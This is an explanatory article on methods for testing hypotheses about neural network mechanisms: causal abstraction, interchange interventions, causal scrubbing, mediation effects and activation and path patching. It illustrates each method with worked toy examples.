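These counts show that behaviour does not determine which components produce it. They don't show that the networks use different algorithms, because one variable might be spread over two units in one network and three in another. He and colleagues also prove, more generally, that every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart that matches its inputs and outputs after any chosen number of steps.

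### Two hypotheses about one network

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2. It uses ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged:

- Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)
- Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2

On the input (5, 3), Y1 is 2, Y2 is 0, Y3 is 8 and the output Z is 5. In general, Y1 + Y2 is the absolute difference between the inputs and Y3 is their sum. Adding the two and halving the result gives the larger input.

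Suppose we want to know what the pair (Y1, Y2) contributes. Here are two hypotheses, each written as a high-level model with output M:

- The comparison hypothesis is that the pair carries only which input is larger. G = 1 if X1 ≥ X2, otherwise 0, and M = X1 if G = 1, otherwise X2.
- The difference hypothesis is that the pair carries the absolute difference. D = |X1 − X2|, and M = (X1 + X2 + D)/2.

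Both models give the right maximum for every pair of positive numbers. The first is closer to what a programmer would write.

### The alignment and the two maps

To choose between the hypotheses, we first have to state how each one corresponds to the network. Geiger and colleagues call this correspondence an alignment, and it has two parts.

The first part, written Π (capital pi), sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each high-level variable and a leftover group for variables the high-level model ignores. Both hypotheses about the maximum network use the same groups. X1, X2 and Z each form their own group, Y1 and Y2 form one together, and Y3 is left over.

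The second part, written π (small pi), is a map for each group that translates the group's activations into a value of its high-level variable. In the difference hypothesis, the map translates the pair (Y1, Y2) into D = Y1 + Y2, and in the comparison hypothesis, into G = 1 if Y1 ≥ Y2 and G = 0 otherwise. The inputs and the output keep their values. A map may be undefined for some activations, but every high-level value must correspond to at least one setting of the group.

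The alignment determines two further maps:

- The state map τ (tau) takes the values of all the network's variables and returns the values of all the high-level variables. Under the difference hypothesis, it turns the state for the input (5, 3) into X1 = 5, X2 = 3, D = 2, M = 5.
- The intervention map ω (omega) takes an intervention on the network and returns the matching intervention on the high-level model. Setting (Y1, Y2) to (4, 0) becomes do(D = 4) under the difference hypothesis and do(G = 1) under the comparison hypothesis.

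The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if the following equation holds for every intervention i to which ω applies:

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, and Solve returns the values of all variables after the intervention. Read aloud, the equation is "tau of Solve of L under i equals Solve of H under omega of i". On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state with tau. On the right, we translate the intervention with omega and then run the high-level model. Both sides must give the same high-level state. Choosing an input counts as an intervention here, so the equation also requires the two models to agree on ordinary runs.

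Geiger and colleagues define ω only for interventions that set whole groups, because setting part of a group may not match any single value of the high-level variable. In the maximum network, if we set Y1 to 4 and leave Y2 alone, Y1 + Y2 is 4 on the input (5, 3) but 6 on the input (3, 5), where Y2 is already 2, so no single value of D matches this intervention. They also leave ω undefined for interventions on variables in the leftover group. For example, setting Y3 to 0 on the input (5, 3) lowers the output from 5 to 1, but neither high-level model has a variable that we could set to predict this.

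### Which hypothesis meets the definition?

If the input is (5, 3) and we set the pair (Y1, Y2) to (4, 0), the network outputs (4 + 0 + 8)/2 = 6. Under the difference hypothesis, D becomes 4, so the predicted output is (5 + 3 + 4)/2 = 6. Under the comparison hypothesis, G is still 1, so the predicted output is X1, which is 5.

The comparison hypothesis is therefore wrong. Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of this network, but it doesn't meet their own definition of one. Leaving (4, 0) out of the translation would not fix this, because the network produces that pair on the input (5, 1) without any intervention. Their printed map also has a smaller error. It gives G = 1 whenever Y1 ≥ 0, which is always true after a ReLU, so the version above compares Y1 with Y2 instead.

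The difference hypothesis passes for all positive inputs. The output depends on the pair only through Y1 + Y2, and this sum equals D whether the network computes the pair or an intervention sets it. Since Y3 equals X1 + X2, the network's output is always (X1 + X2 + D)/2, as in the high-level model.

A probe could still determine from the pair, without error, which input is larger, because Y1 is positive exactly when X1 is larger. The network loses this information in the next step, when it adds Y1 and Y2. With so few neurons, we can show this by algebra, but in a trained network researchers usually have to run experiments, such as swapping internal states between inputs.

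### Three ways to simplify a model

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: marginalising variables, merging variables and merging values.

Marginalising removes a variable and connects its parents directly to its children. Without Y3, the output of the maximum network becomes Z = (Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2)/2. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proves that we can safely remove a variable from an acyclic model if no permitted intervention sets it. We can also remove variables that have no children.

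Merging treats several variables as one. For example, Y1 and Y2 become a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers. This keeps all the information, but we can no longer set Y1 and Y2 separately.

Merging values treats different values of a variable as the same value. This step most often needs checking, because merged values must have the same effect on the rest of the high-level model. The difference hypothesis merges (2, 0) with (0, 2), which is valid because both add 1 to the output. The comparison hypothesis merges (2, 0) with (4, 0), but these add 1 and 2, so they don't meet the requirement.

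Medical researchers once made a similar mistake with cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Setting total cholesterol to a particular level isn't a well-defined intervention unless we specify which type changes.

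A sum or an average can replace a group of variables when its members are interchangeable. For a linear model with two groups of variables, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can replace each group by its average if every member of the first group has the same total effect on the second. Y1 and Y2 are interchangeable in this sense because each enters the output with weight 1/2. If their weights differed, their sum would not determine the output, and the difference hypothesis would fail too.

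A variable can also be too detailed. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If we explain a peck by saying that the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. A variable that merges all shades of red gives a better explanation.

In the maximum network, no correct description of the pair can be coarser than D, because changing D while holding the inputs fixed always changes the output. A model that marginalises all three hidden neurons and keeps only M = max(X1, X2) is also a correct abstraction, but it describes only the behaviour and contains no hypothesis about the mechanism. Several high-level models can thus be correct for the same network, and some explain very little.

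### Where the definition comes from

The equation with τ and ω predates its use on neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues wanted to know when two models describe the same system at different levels of detail, such as a gas described by the motion of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. They called one probabilistic model an exact transformation of another if, for every permitted intervention, translating the low-level results gives the same probability distribution as running the high-level model under the translated intervention. They also required ω to preserve order, meaning that if one intervention adds to another, its translation adds to the other's translation. Otherwise the undisturbed system could correspond to a high-level model in which someone had already intervened.

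Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too permissive. Two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if neither permits any intervention and each has only one outside state with positive probability. In each direction, τ can send every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other.

In a second example, X2 copies X1 in one model, while X1 and X2 are independent in the other. Suppose we may only set X1 in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second. The results then always match, and each model is again an exact transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link. Similarly, a researcher who always sets two neurons to the same value could not tell from the results whether one neuron affects the other.

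Beckers and Halpern therefore added restrictions in stages. First, τ must determine ω, so that nobody can choose the matching interventions separately, and τ must reach every high-level state. Strong abstraction also requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. Constructive abstraction further requires each high-level variable to come from a separate group of low-level variables. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and Geiger and colleagues adapted it for neural networks.

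Some sensible descriptions don't meet the stricter versions. In one example, Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its mass, velocity and height at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Changing the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the velocity and the height, so setting the mass alone has no fixed counterpart among interventions on the energies. The description still works if we permit only interventions that set all three quantities together. A neuron that contributes to two high-level variables raises the same difficulty.

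*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Geiger and others with first using the theory to interpret AI models. Interpretability researchers know the low-level model perfectly, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) observes, so a hypothesis about a network can't fail because that model is wrong.

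The final version of Geiger and colleagues' theory, published in 2025, leaves out probability because the networks are deterministic. States therefore have to match on every run, not just in distribution. The theory also allows interventions on quantities spread over many neurons, which separate groups of neurons can't capture.

### Hypotheses that are only approximately right

A single mismatch is enough to make an exact abstraction fail, and a trained network is unlikely to match a small causal model perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* therefore describes work on large models as aiming at approximate abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues had already suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) developed this idea.

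In the general version by Geiger and colleagues, the analyst makes three choices:

- a measure of how similar or how far apart two high-level states are;
- a probability distribution over the permitted interventions;
- a statistic, such as the average, that turns the results into one number.

For each intervention, we compare the two sides of the exact equation using the chosen measure, and then summarise the results across all interventions. The 2019 paper summarised them with the largest distance instead of an average.

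These choices can change the measured error of the comparison hypothesis even when the network and the hypothesis stay the same. On the input (5, 3), suppose we set (Y1, Y2) to (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) or (4, 0) with equal probability. The network outputs 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, while the hypothesis always predicts 5. The average error is 0.6, the largest error is 1, and the prediction is exactly right one time in five. If we use only the middle three settings, the average error falls to 1/3 and the largest to 0.5.

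Distances between numbers are easy to define, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a meaningful distance is hard to find when the high-level model works with discrete symbols. If a model should have answered "Paris", for instance, it isn't obvious whether "Rome" is a smaller error than "Berlin". One can count exact matches, but this treats all errors alike.

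An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. A hypothesis that matches the network 80 per cent of the time might fail at random, or it might always fail on one kind of input and never on the others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the inputs on which a hypothesis is highly accurate and examining how they differ from the rest. The difference may point to a variable that the hypothesis lacks. In a toy logic task, applying the method repeatedly recovered a high-level hypothesis from scratch.

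The difference hypothesis has such a boundary if we allow negative inputs. On the input (−3, −5), Y3 is ReLU(−8) = 0, so the network outputs 1, while the hypothesis predicts the true maximum, −3. The hypothesis and the network agree whenever X1 + X2 is at least 0. Finding this boundary would give an analyst a good clue that the network applies a ReLU to the sum, a step that the high-level model omits.

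### What a complete hypothesis includes

"These two neurons compute the difference" is too vague to test. A complete version for the maximum network specifies five things:

- Variables: the inputs X1 and X2, the difference D, which is at least 0, and the output M.
- Functions: D = |X1 − X2| and M = (X1 + X2 + D)/2.
- Alignment: the pair (Y1, Y2) corresponds to D through D = Y1 + Y2. X1, X2 and Z correspond to X1, X2 and M without any change of value, and Y3 is left over.
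- Permitted interventions: setting either input, the pair (Y1, Y2), the output, or any combination of these.
- Input range: positive numbers.

An approximate hypothesis also needs the measure, the distribution over interventions and the statistic.

A hypothesis should state which interventions are permitted, because this can determine which hypothesis is right. If we may set only the inputs, the comparison hypothesis also meets the condition. G then always matches the sign of the difference and M is always the maximum, because we never set the pair to a value that doesn't belong to the current input. The alignment needs limits too, since even a wrong hypothesis can pass if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated.

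## How does swapping internal states test the hypothesis?

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input while setting some internal part to the value it takes on a different input. Because that value comes from another run, they don't need to know in advance which activations stand for which value of a high-level variable. They also don't need to check the causal abstraction by algebra, which is impossible in a network with thousands of activations. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the experiment, and later work on causal abstraction relies on it.

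### One swap, step by step

The test needs a high-level model and a guess about which group of activations corresponds to one of its variables.

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the group's activations.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations and recompute everything downstream.
4. Run the high-level model on the source and note the variable's value. Then run the model on the base with the variable set to that value.
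5. Compare the two outputs.

Steps 1 to 3 alone, followed by a measurement of how much the output changed, amount to activation patching without a high-level model.

In the maximum network, the comparison hypothesis is that the pair (Y1, Y2) encodes only which input is larger, and the difference hypothesis is that the pair encodes the absolute difference between the inputs.

Suppose the base input is (5, 3) and the source input is (7, 3). The pair is (4, 0) on the source, and inserting it into the run on the base makes the network output 6, which is not the maximum of either input. The difference hypothesis correctly predicts 6. The comparison hypothesis predicts that the output will stay at 5, because the first number is larger in both inputs, so it fails the test.

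Nobody had to specify how the pair encodes the difference, because in the theory of Geiger and colleagues the runs determine the encoding. The group's activations on an input represent the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, the encoding is inconsistent and the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that the pair encodes X1. The inputs (5, 3) and (7, 5) both produce the activations (2, 0), which would have to represent both 5 and 7.

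A swap can also involve several groups, each with its own source, which matters when a network has backups. If three neurons each copy the input bit and the output follows the majority, swapping one neuron never changes the output, but swapping two can. Each neuron would therefore look irrelevant if tested alone.

For a small task, researchers can run every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate results ("the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches") and 531,441 swaps that set both. The network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction for every swap.

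### Which pairs of inputs are informative?

Some swaps can't tell the two hypotheses about the maximum network apart. In this table the base is always (5, 3).

| Source | Inserted (Y1, Y2) | Network's output | Comparison hypothesis | Difference hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| (3, 5) | (0, 2) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| (4, 8) | (0, 4) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| (8, 6) | (2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

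The source (8, 6) is useless because it replaces (2, 0) with (2, 0). The comparison hypothesis gives the right output only when X1 − X2 is the same for the source and the base. The inserted state is then identical to the one already there, so the hypothesis succeeds only when the swap changes nothing.

How often the comparison hypothesis is right depends on the inputs. If both numbers range over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of inputs, and the hypothesis is right on 670 of them, or 6.7 per cent. If an experimenter used only inputs whose first number is exactly 2 larger than the second, it would be right every time. The experimenter can quickly compute both hypotheses' predictions before running the network, so it's easy to look for pairs on which they differ.

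*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* calls a pair of inputs impactful if the swap changes the high-level model's output. Keeping only impactful pairs removes idle swaps, but it can also remove evidence against a hypothesis. For the comparison hypothesis, the swap from (7, 3) is not impactful because the predicted output is 5 with or without it, but the network's output changes to 6, which refutes the hypothesis. A good test set therefore includes pairs on which the output should change, to check that the group carries the variable, and pairs on which it should stay the same, to check that the group carries nothing else that affects the output.

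### What does a score of 85 per cent mean?

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and the source are always the same input, it equals the share of ordinary runs on which the two agree.

A hypothesis can score well even if the component it names has no effect on the output. In the copied-bit network (H1 = X, H2 = X, Y = H1), suppose the hypothesis is that H2 carries the input to the output. Swapping H2 has no effect, so the network returns the base's bit, while the hypothesis predicts the source's bit. These match whenever the two bits are equal. With fair bits, this wrong hypothesis scores 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of the inputs are 1, it scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent, even though it scores zero on pairs whose bits differ.

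With that lopsided mix of inputs, a score of 85 per cent would be poor. Pairs with equal bits could supply 82 points, leaving 3 from the 18 per cent of pairs whose bits differ, so the hypothesis might be right on only one in six of those. With fair bits, the same score would mean that it was right on at least 70 per cent of the pairs whose bits differ. To interpret a score, readers therefore also need to know what an inert component would have scored and how the hypothesis did on each kind of pair.

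Each swap involves two inputs, so a score of 85 per cent does not mean that the network follows the algorithm on 85 per cent of inputs. Some failures may be unrelated to the mechanism. If the network gets 10 per cent of ordinary questions wrong and the high-level model always answers correctly, the two will disagree on those questions even without a swap. A score from a sample of input pairs also has a margin of error.

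### The first tests on language models

In a 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues tested the language model BERT after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each of the 2,678 examples differ by one word. For example, if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference would work only in the other direction.

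The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words is more general. The algorithm reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not". The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store the variable (12 layers at each of three positions in the text). Probes read the variable accurately at 34 of them, which did little to narrow the choice. After trying random swaps at all 36, the researchers chose the third layer, at the changed word in the second sentence. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

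The researchers then searched for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result. The largest had 98 members, and others had 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would have been below 10⁻⁸. That rules out pure chance, but a different, equally regular mechanism would also produce larger sets than chance would. The largest set covers less than 4 per cent of the data, and the researchers selected it because the hypothesis held there. However, their quick search could have missed larger sets, and they noted that BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs.

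*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* repeated the experiment in 2021 on harder sentences, with quantifiers such as "every" and "not every" as well as negation, adjectives and adverbs. BERT labelled 88 per cent of the test examples correctly, compared with 46 per cent for a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network. The high-level model was a tree that works out the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. The researchers tested one node of the tree at a time. At each candidate location they ran a million swaps, using 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly.

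For almost every node, they found a location in BERT where the hypothesis held on a substantial set of examples. The sets were much smaller for the LSTM. For the relation between the two object phrases (such as "stale bread" and "bread"), the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's adjective. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

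This is better evidence than the probes offered, but it has weaknesses. A set of examples counted if it contained at least one impactful pair, so most of its swaps might have been ones that should change nothing. Testing each node separately also doesn't show whether BERT combines the nodes as the tree does. BERT was also trained on the intermediate steps, because its training data included labels for the relations between matching phrases. Without these labels, its test accuracy fell from 88.5 to 54.5 per cent.

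The size of the largest set in which every swap succeeds is also a strict measure. If 15 per cent of swaps failed at random, the standard estimate for random graphs implies that the largest such set among 1,000 examples would have fewer than 30 members, even though interchange intervention accuracy would be 85 per cent. Later work mostly reports the accuracy instead, though the 2026 method of Li and colleagues keeps the older idea by searching for the inputs on which a hypothesis is highly accurate.

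*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) described the BERT result as a partial representation of the relations between phrases, and predicted that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it were trained to represent them fully. Such training also avoids a problem that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, which is that researchers have to guess which alignments to test and can miss a real structure if they guess wrong. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the algorithm only at the chosen location, and the network may still run the same algorithm somewhere else.

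Researchers still use swaps of this kind. He and colleagues relied on them in their 2026 comparison of networks that behave alike.

### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a mechanism also implies that many things don't affect the network's behaviour, and a second test checks those claims. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaces every activation that can be replaced under the hypothesis and measures whether the network still performs its task.

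The procedure starts at the output with a randomly chosen reference input and works backwards:

- If the hypothesis gives a component no role, the procedure replaces its activation with the one from a random input.
- If the hypothesis matches a component to a high-level variable, the procedure picks another input at random on which that variable has the same value as on the reference input. It then repeats the whole process for everything that feeds into the component, with the new input as the reference.

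After the swaps, the network computes its answer using internal states from many different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be as good as before.

Under the comparison hypothesis, the procedure may replace the pair (Y1, Y2) for the input (5, 3) with the pair from any input whose first number is larger. Using the pair from (7, 3) changes the output from 5 to 6, so the hypothesis fails here too. Under the difference hypothesis, the pair can only come from inputs whose two numbers differ by 2. Using the pair from (4, 6), which is (0, 2), leaves the output at 5.

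Redwood Research scored hypotheses by the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A score of 100 per cent means the loss equals that of the intact network, and 0 per cent means it equals the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. They tested the method on a small network that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic claim was that three attention heads supply the information used to produce the output. Two of them check that the string opens correctly and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding a detailed account of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88 per cent, and adding one for the third head instead gave 84 per cent. With both accounts included, the score was 72 per cent, and a single answer could draw on as many as 51 inputs.

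The other test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The simple textbook account of how a two-layer model does this scored 35 per cent. The score rose to 86 per cent when the researchers let information flow along more routes, for example by allowing the model to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Part of such a rise can come from allowing fewer replacements, since each role added to a hypothesis protects some activations from being replaced. A hypothesis that every activation carries the entire input would score 100 per cent, because no activation could be replaced with a different one. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements. One of the researchers later commented on the post that he no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. Interchange intervention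 accuracy has a more literal meaning, as the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

### Where the two tests disagree

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which replacements are allowed. It never sets a variable in that model to a new value, so it can't detect a wrong claim about what would happen if a variable changed.

In the copied-bit network, for example, the output copies H1 and ignores H2. Suppose the hypothesis is that both neurons carry the input bit and that the output is 1 only if both are 1. This predicts the right output on ordinary runs, because the two copies always agree. Causal scrubbing may replace each neuron's value only with one from an input that has the same bit. That value is identical, so the output doesn't change and the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. A single interchange intervention refutes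 it. With base input 1 and source input 0, swapping H2 should make the output 0, but the network still outputs 1.

A hypothesis can also pass interchange interventions but fail causal scrubbing. The difference hypothesis passes every interchange intervention on the pair (Y1, Y2), even though it leaves out Y3. In a causal abstraction, a neuron left out of the hypothesis keeps working as usual, so Y3 still carries the sum of the inputs to the output. Causal scrubbing treats such a neuron as irrelevant and can replace its value with one from another input. For the input (5, 3), it might take Y3 = 13 from the input (9, 4), and the output would then be (2 + 0 + 13)/2 = 7.5 instead of 5. To pass, the hypothesis needs another variable, S = X1 + X2, matched to Y3. Causal scrubbing can thus expose a missing part of a hypothesis, while interchange interventions can expose a false claim about what a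 variable does.

Causal scrubbing is also limited by the data, because it can replace an activation only with one from another input that gives the variable exactly the same value. For a continuous variable, there may be no such input. If the variable is the difference between two arbitrary real numbers, X1 and X2, two inputs in a sample will almost never have exactly the same difference. An interchange intervention can use any source input, because the high-level model predicts a new output for whatever difference the source has.

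## How is an effect divided among components and paths?

Before researchers have a hypothesis to test with interchange interventions, they often measure how much each part of a network contributes to a behaviour. When a change in the input changes the output, some of the effect may pass through a particular attention head and the rest around it. An internal variable that transmits part of an effect is called a mediator. Epidemiologists defined the mediated and unmediated parts of an effect decades ago, and found that they don't always add up to the total effect.

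### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

Let X be the treatment, M the mediator and Y the outcome. M(x) is the value M takes when the treatment is x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when the treatment is x and M is set to m. As X goes from 0 to 1, there are three effects to measure:

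- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). X changes and M responds as usual.
- Natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). X changes, but M keeps the value it had before.
- Natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). X stays at 0, but M takes the value it would have had if X had changed.

For a population, each effect is an average over its members. A natural direct effect keeps each patient at the aspirin level they would have without treatment, while a controlled direct effect fixes one level for everyone. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, but their controlled direct effect is not if everyone is given aspirin. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding other variables constant can't block the direct arrow from X to Y.

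A trial can't observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient whose aspirin intake depends on the treatment, because a doctor would have to give the drug together with exactly the aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that if treatment and mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both can't separate the direct and indirect effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the definitions to language models, where researchers can rerun the same sentence.

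### Why the parts may not add up

Suppose Y = X + M + 2XM and M = X. When X goes from 0 to 1, M does too, and Y rises from 0 to 4, so the total effect is 4. If X goes from 0 to 1 while M stays at 0, Y rises to 1, so the direct effect is 1. If M goes from 0 to 1 while X stays at 0, Y also rises to 1, so the indirect effect is 1.

The remaining 2 comes from the term 2XM, which adds nothing unless X and M both change. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compute this part as

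[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)],

which is (4 − 1 − 1 + 0) × 1 = 2. One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group turns into a female. The group of males produces the female, but offspring require both her and a male, so the whole effect of the males on offspring is interaction.

M's share of the effect also depends on the starting value of X. If X is 1 and we set M back to 0, Y falls by 3, from 4 to 1. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here gives 1 − (−3) = 4.

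*Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) gives the two standard ways to split the total effect. One adds a "pure" direct effect to a "total" indirect effect (here 1 + 3), which assigns the interaction to the mediator. The other adds a "total" direct effect to a "pure" indirect effect (here 3 + 1), which assigns the interaction to the direct path. Readers have to check which version a paper uses, because Pearl's natural indirect effect is 1 in this example, while *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the same name for the version that equals 3.

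### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching measures indirect effects for one pair of prompts at a time. The experimenter picks a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the component is sufficient to restore it.
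- Noising copies the activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component is necessary to maintain it.

In the example above, let X = 1 be the clean prompt. Restoring M in the corrupted run raises Y from 0 to 1, and this increase is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Corrupting M in the clean run lowers Y from 4 to 1. Researchers often report these effects as a share of the gap between the two runs, which Asiaee defines as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). Restoring M recovers 25 per cent of the gap, while corrupting M removes 75 per cent.

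The choice of prompts determines which effect the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, and patching from the same phrase in Italian locates those that process the language. Components with the same activation on both prompts show no effect, however important they are.

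*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), gives an example outside language. A network classified one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. The researchers copied the output of the first feed-forward module from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. The same happened with the second and third modules. Copying any one of these outputs was therefore enough to change the answer for this pair of recordings, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network needs all three modules to recognise a vacuum cleaner.

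Patching every component separately takes one run per component. Attribution patching uses two ordinary runs and one backward pass to approximate all the results. The backward pass computes how fast the output changes with each activation, and the method multiplies this rate by the difference in that activation between the two runs. This straight-line estimate can miss effects that begin only after a large change. If the output is ReLU(M − 0.5) and M goes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 0.5, but the estimate is 0 because the function is flat at M = 0.

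### An AND gate and an OR gate

Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A network that computes A AND B and a network that computes A OR B would then both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output function | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | stays 0: A is not sufficient | falls to 0: A is necessary |
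| A OR B | rises to 1: A is sufficient | stays 1: A is not necessary |

A researcher who only restores activations would conclude that A is irrelevant in the AND network and decisive in the OR network. One who only corrupts them would conclude the opposite. Both sets of measurements are correct, because A's effect depends on B, which is 0 in the restoring experiment and 1 in the corrupting experiment.

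The order of components in the network also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring only the neuron repairs it, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the head's contribution, but restoring only the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring components (denoising) therefore finds a set of components through which all the needed information passes, while corrupting them (noising) is better at finding the steps before that set.

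Joshi and colleagues warn that papers often present a component as the mechanism for a behaviour after testing only one direction, and they recommend testing both. Researchers who claim that a component is necessary should also state what they replaced its activation with.

The replacement matters because removing a component and patching it are different experiments. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simple model of one network block. The effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's values on the two prompts, while the effect of removal depends on its value on one of them, so neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, if the value is 5 on both prompts, patching changes nothing, but removal takes away all 5.

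Experimenters can sometimes choose inputs that disable a backup. *THEIA* (2026) studied a network that had learned logic with three values: true, false and unknown. In one test, the network computed "first OR second" with the second input held at false, so the answer depended only on the first input. The researchers copied the internal vector for the first input from a run in which that input was unknown into a run in which it was true. The answer changed from true to unknown in all 4,719 pairs, across five trained networks. If the second input had been true, a correct network would have answered "true" with or without the patch.

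Current tools offer both directions. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default, with the preferred and rejected answers as its pair. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) tests sufficiency more strictly in a protein model by setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the behaviour persists. Zeroing so many components can put a network into states it never reaches on its own.

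### From components to paths

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. To find out which paths matter, researchers use path patching, which passes the new activation along only selected connections.

Suppose A = X and B = A in two networks. The first computes Y = 3B and the second Y = A + 2B. Restoring A from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 3 in both, so ordinary patching of A can't distinguish them. If we pass the restored value only along the direct connection from A to Y, the first network's output stays at 0 and the second's rises to 1. If we pass it only through B, the outputs are 3 and 2. Pearl's 2001 paper had already defined such path-specific effects by giving each function the new values of its arguments along the chosen paths and the old values along all others.

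Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for language models. To measure the effect of one attention head, the sender, on a later component, the receiver, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the changed prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their original activations. Record the value this gives the receiver.
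3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and measure the output.

The feed-forward layers are not frozen, so "direct" here means that the effect doesn't pass through another attention head.

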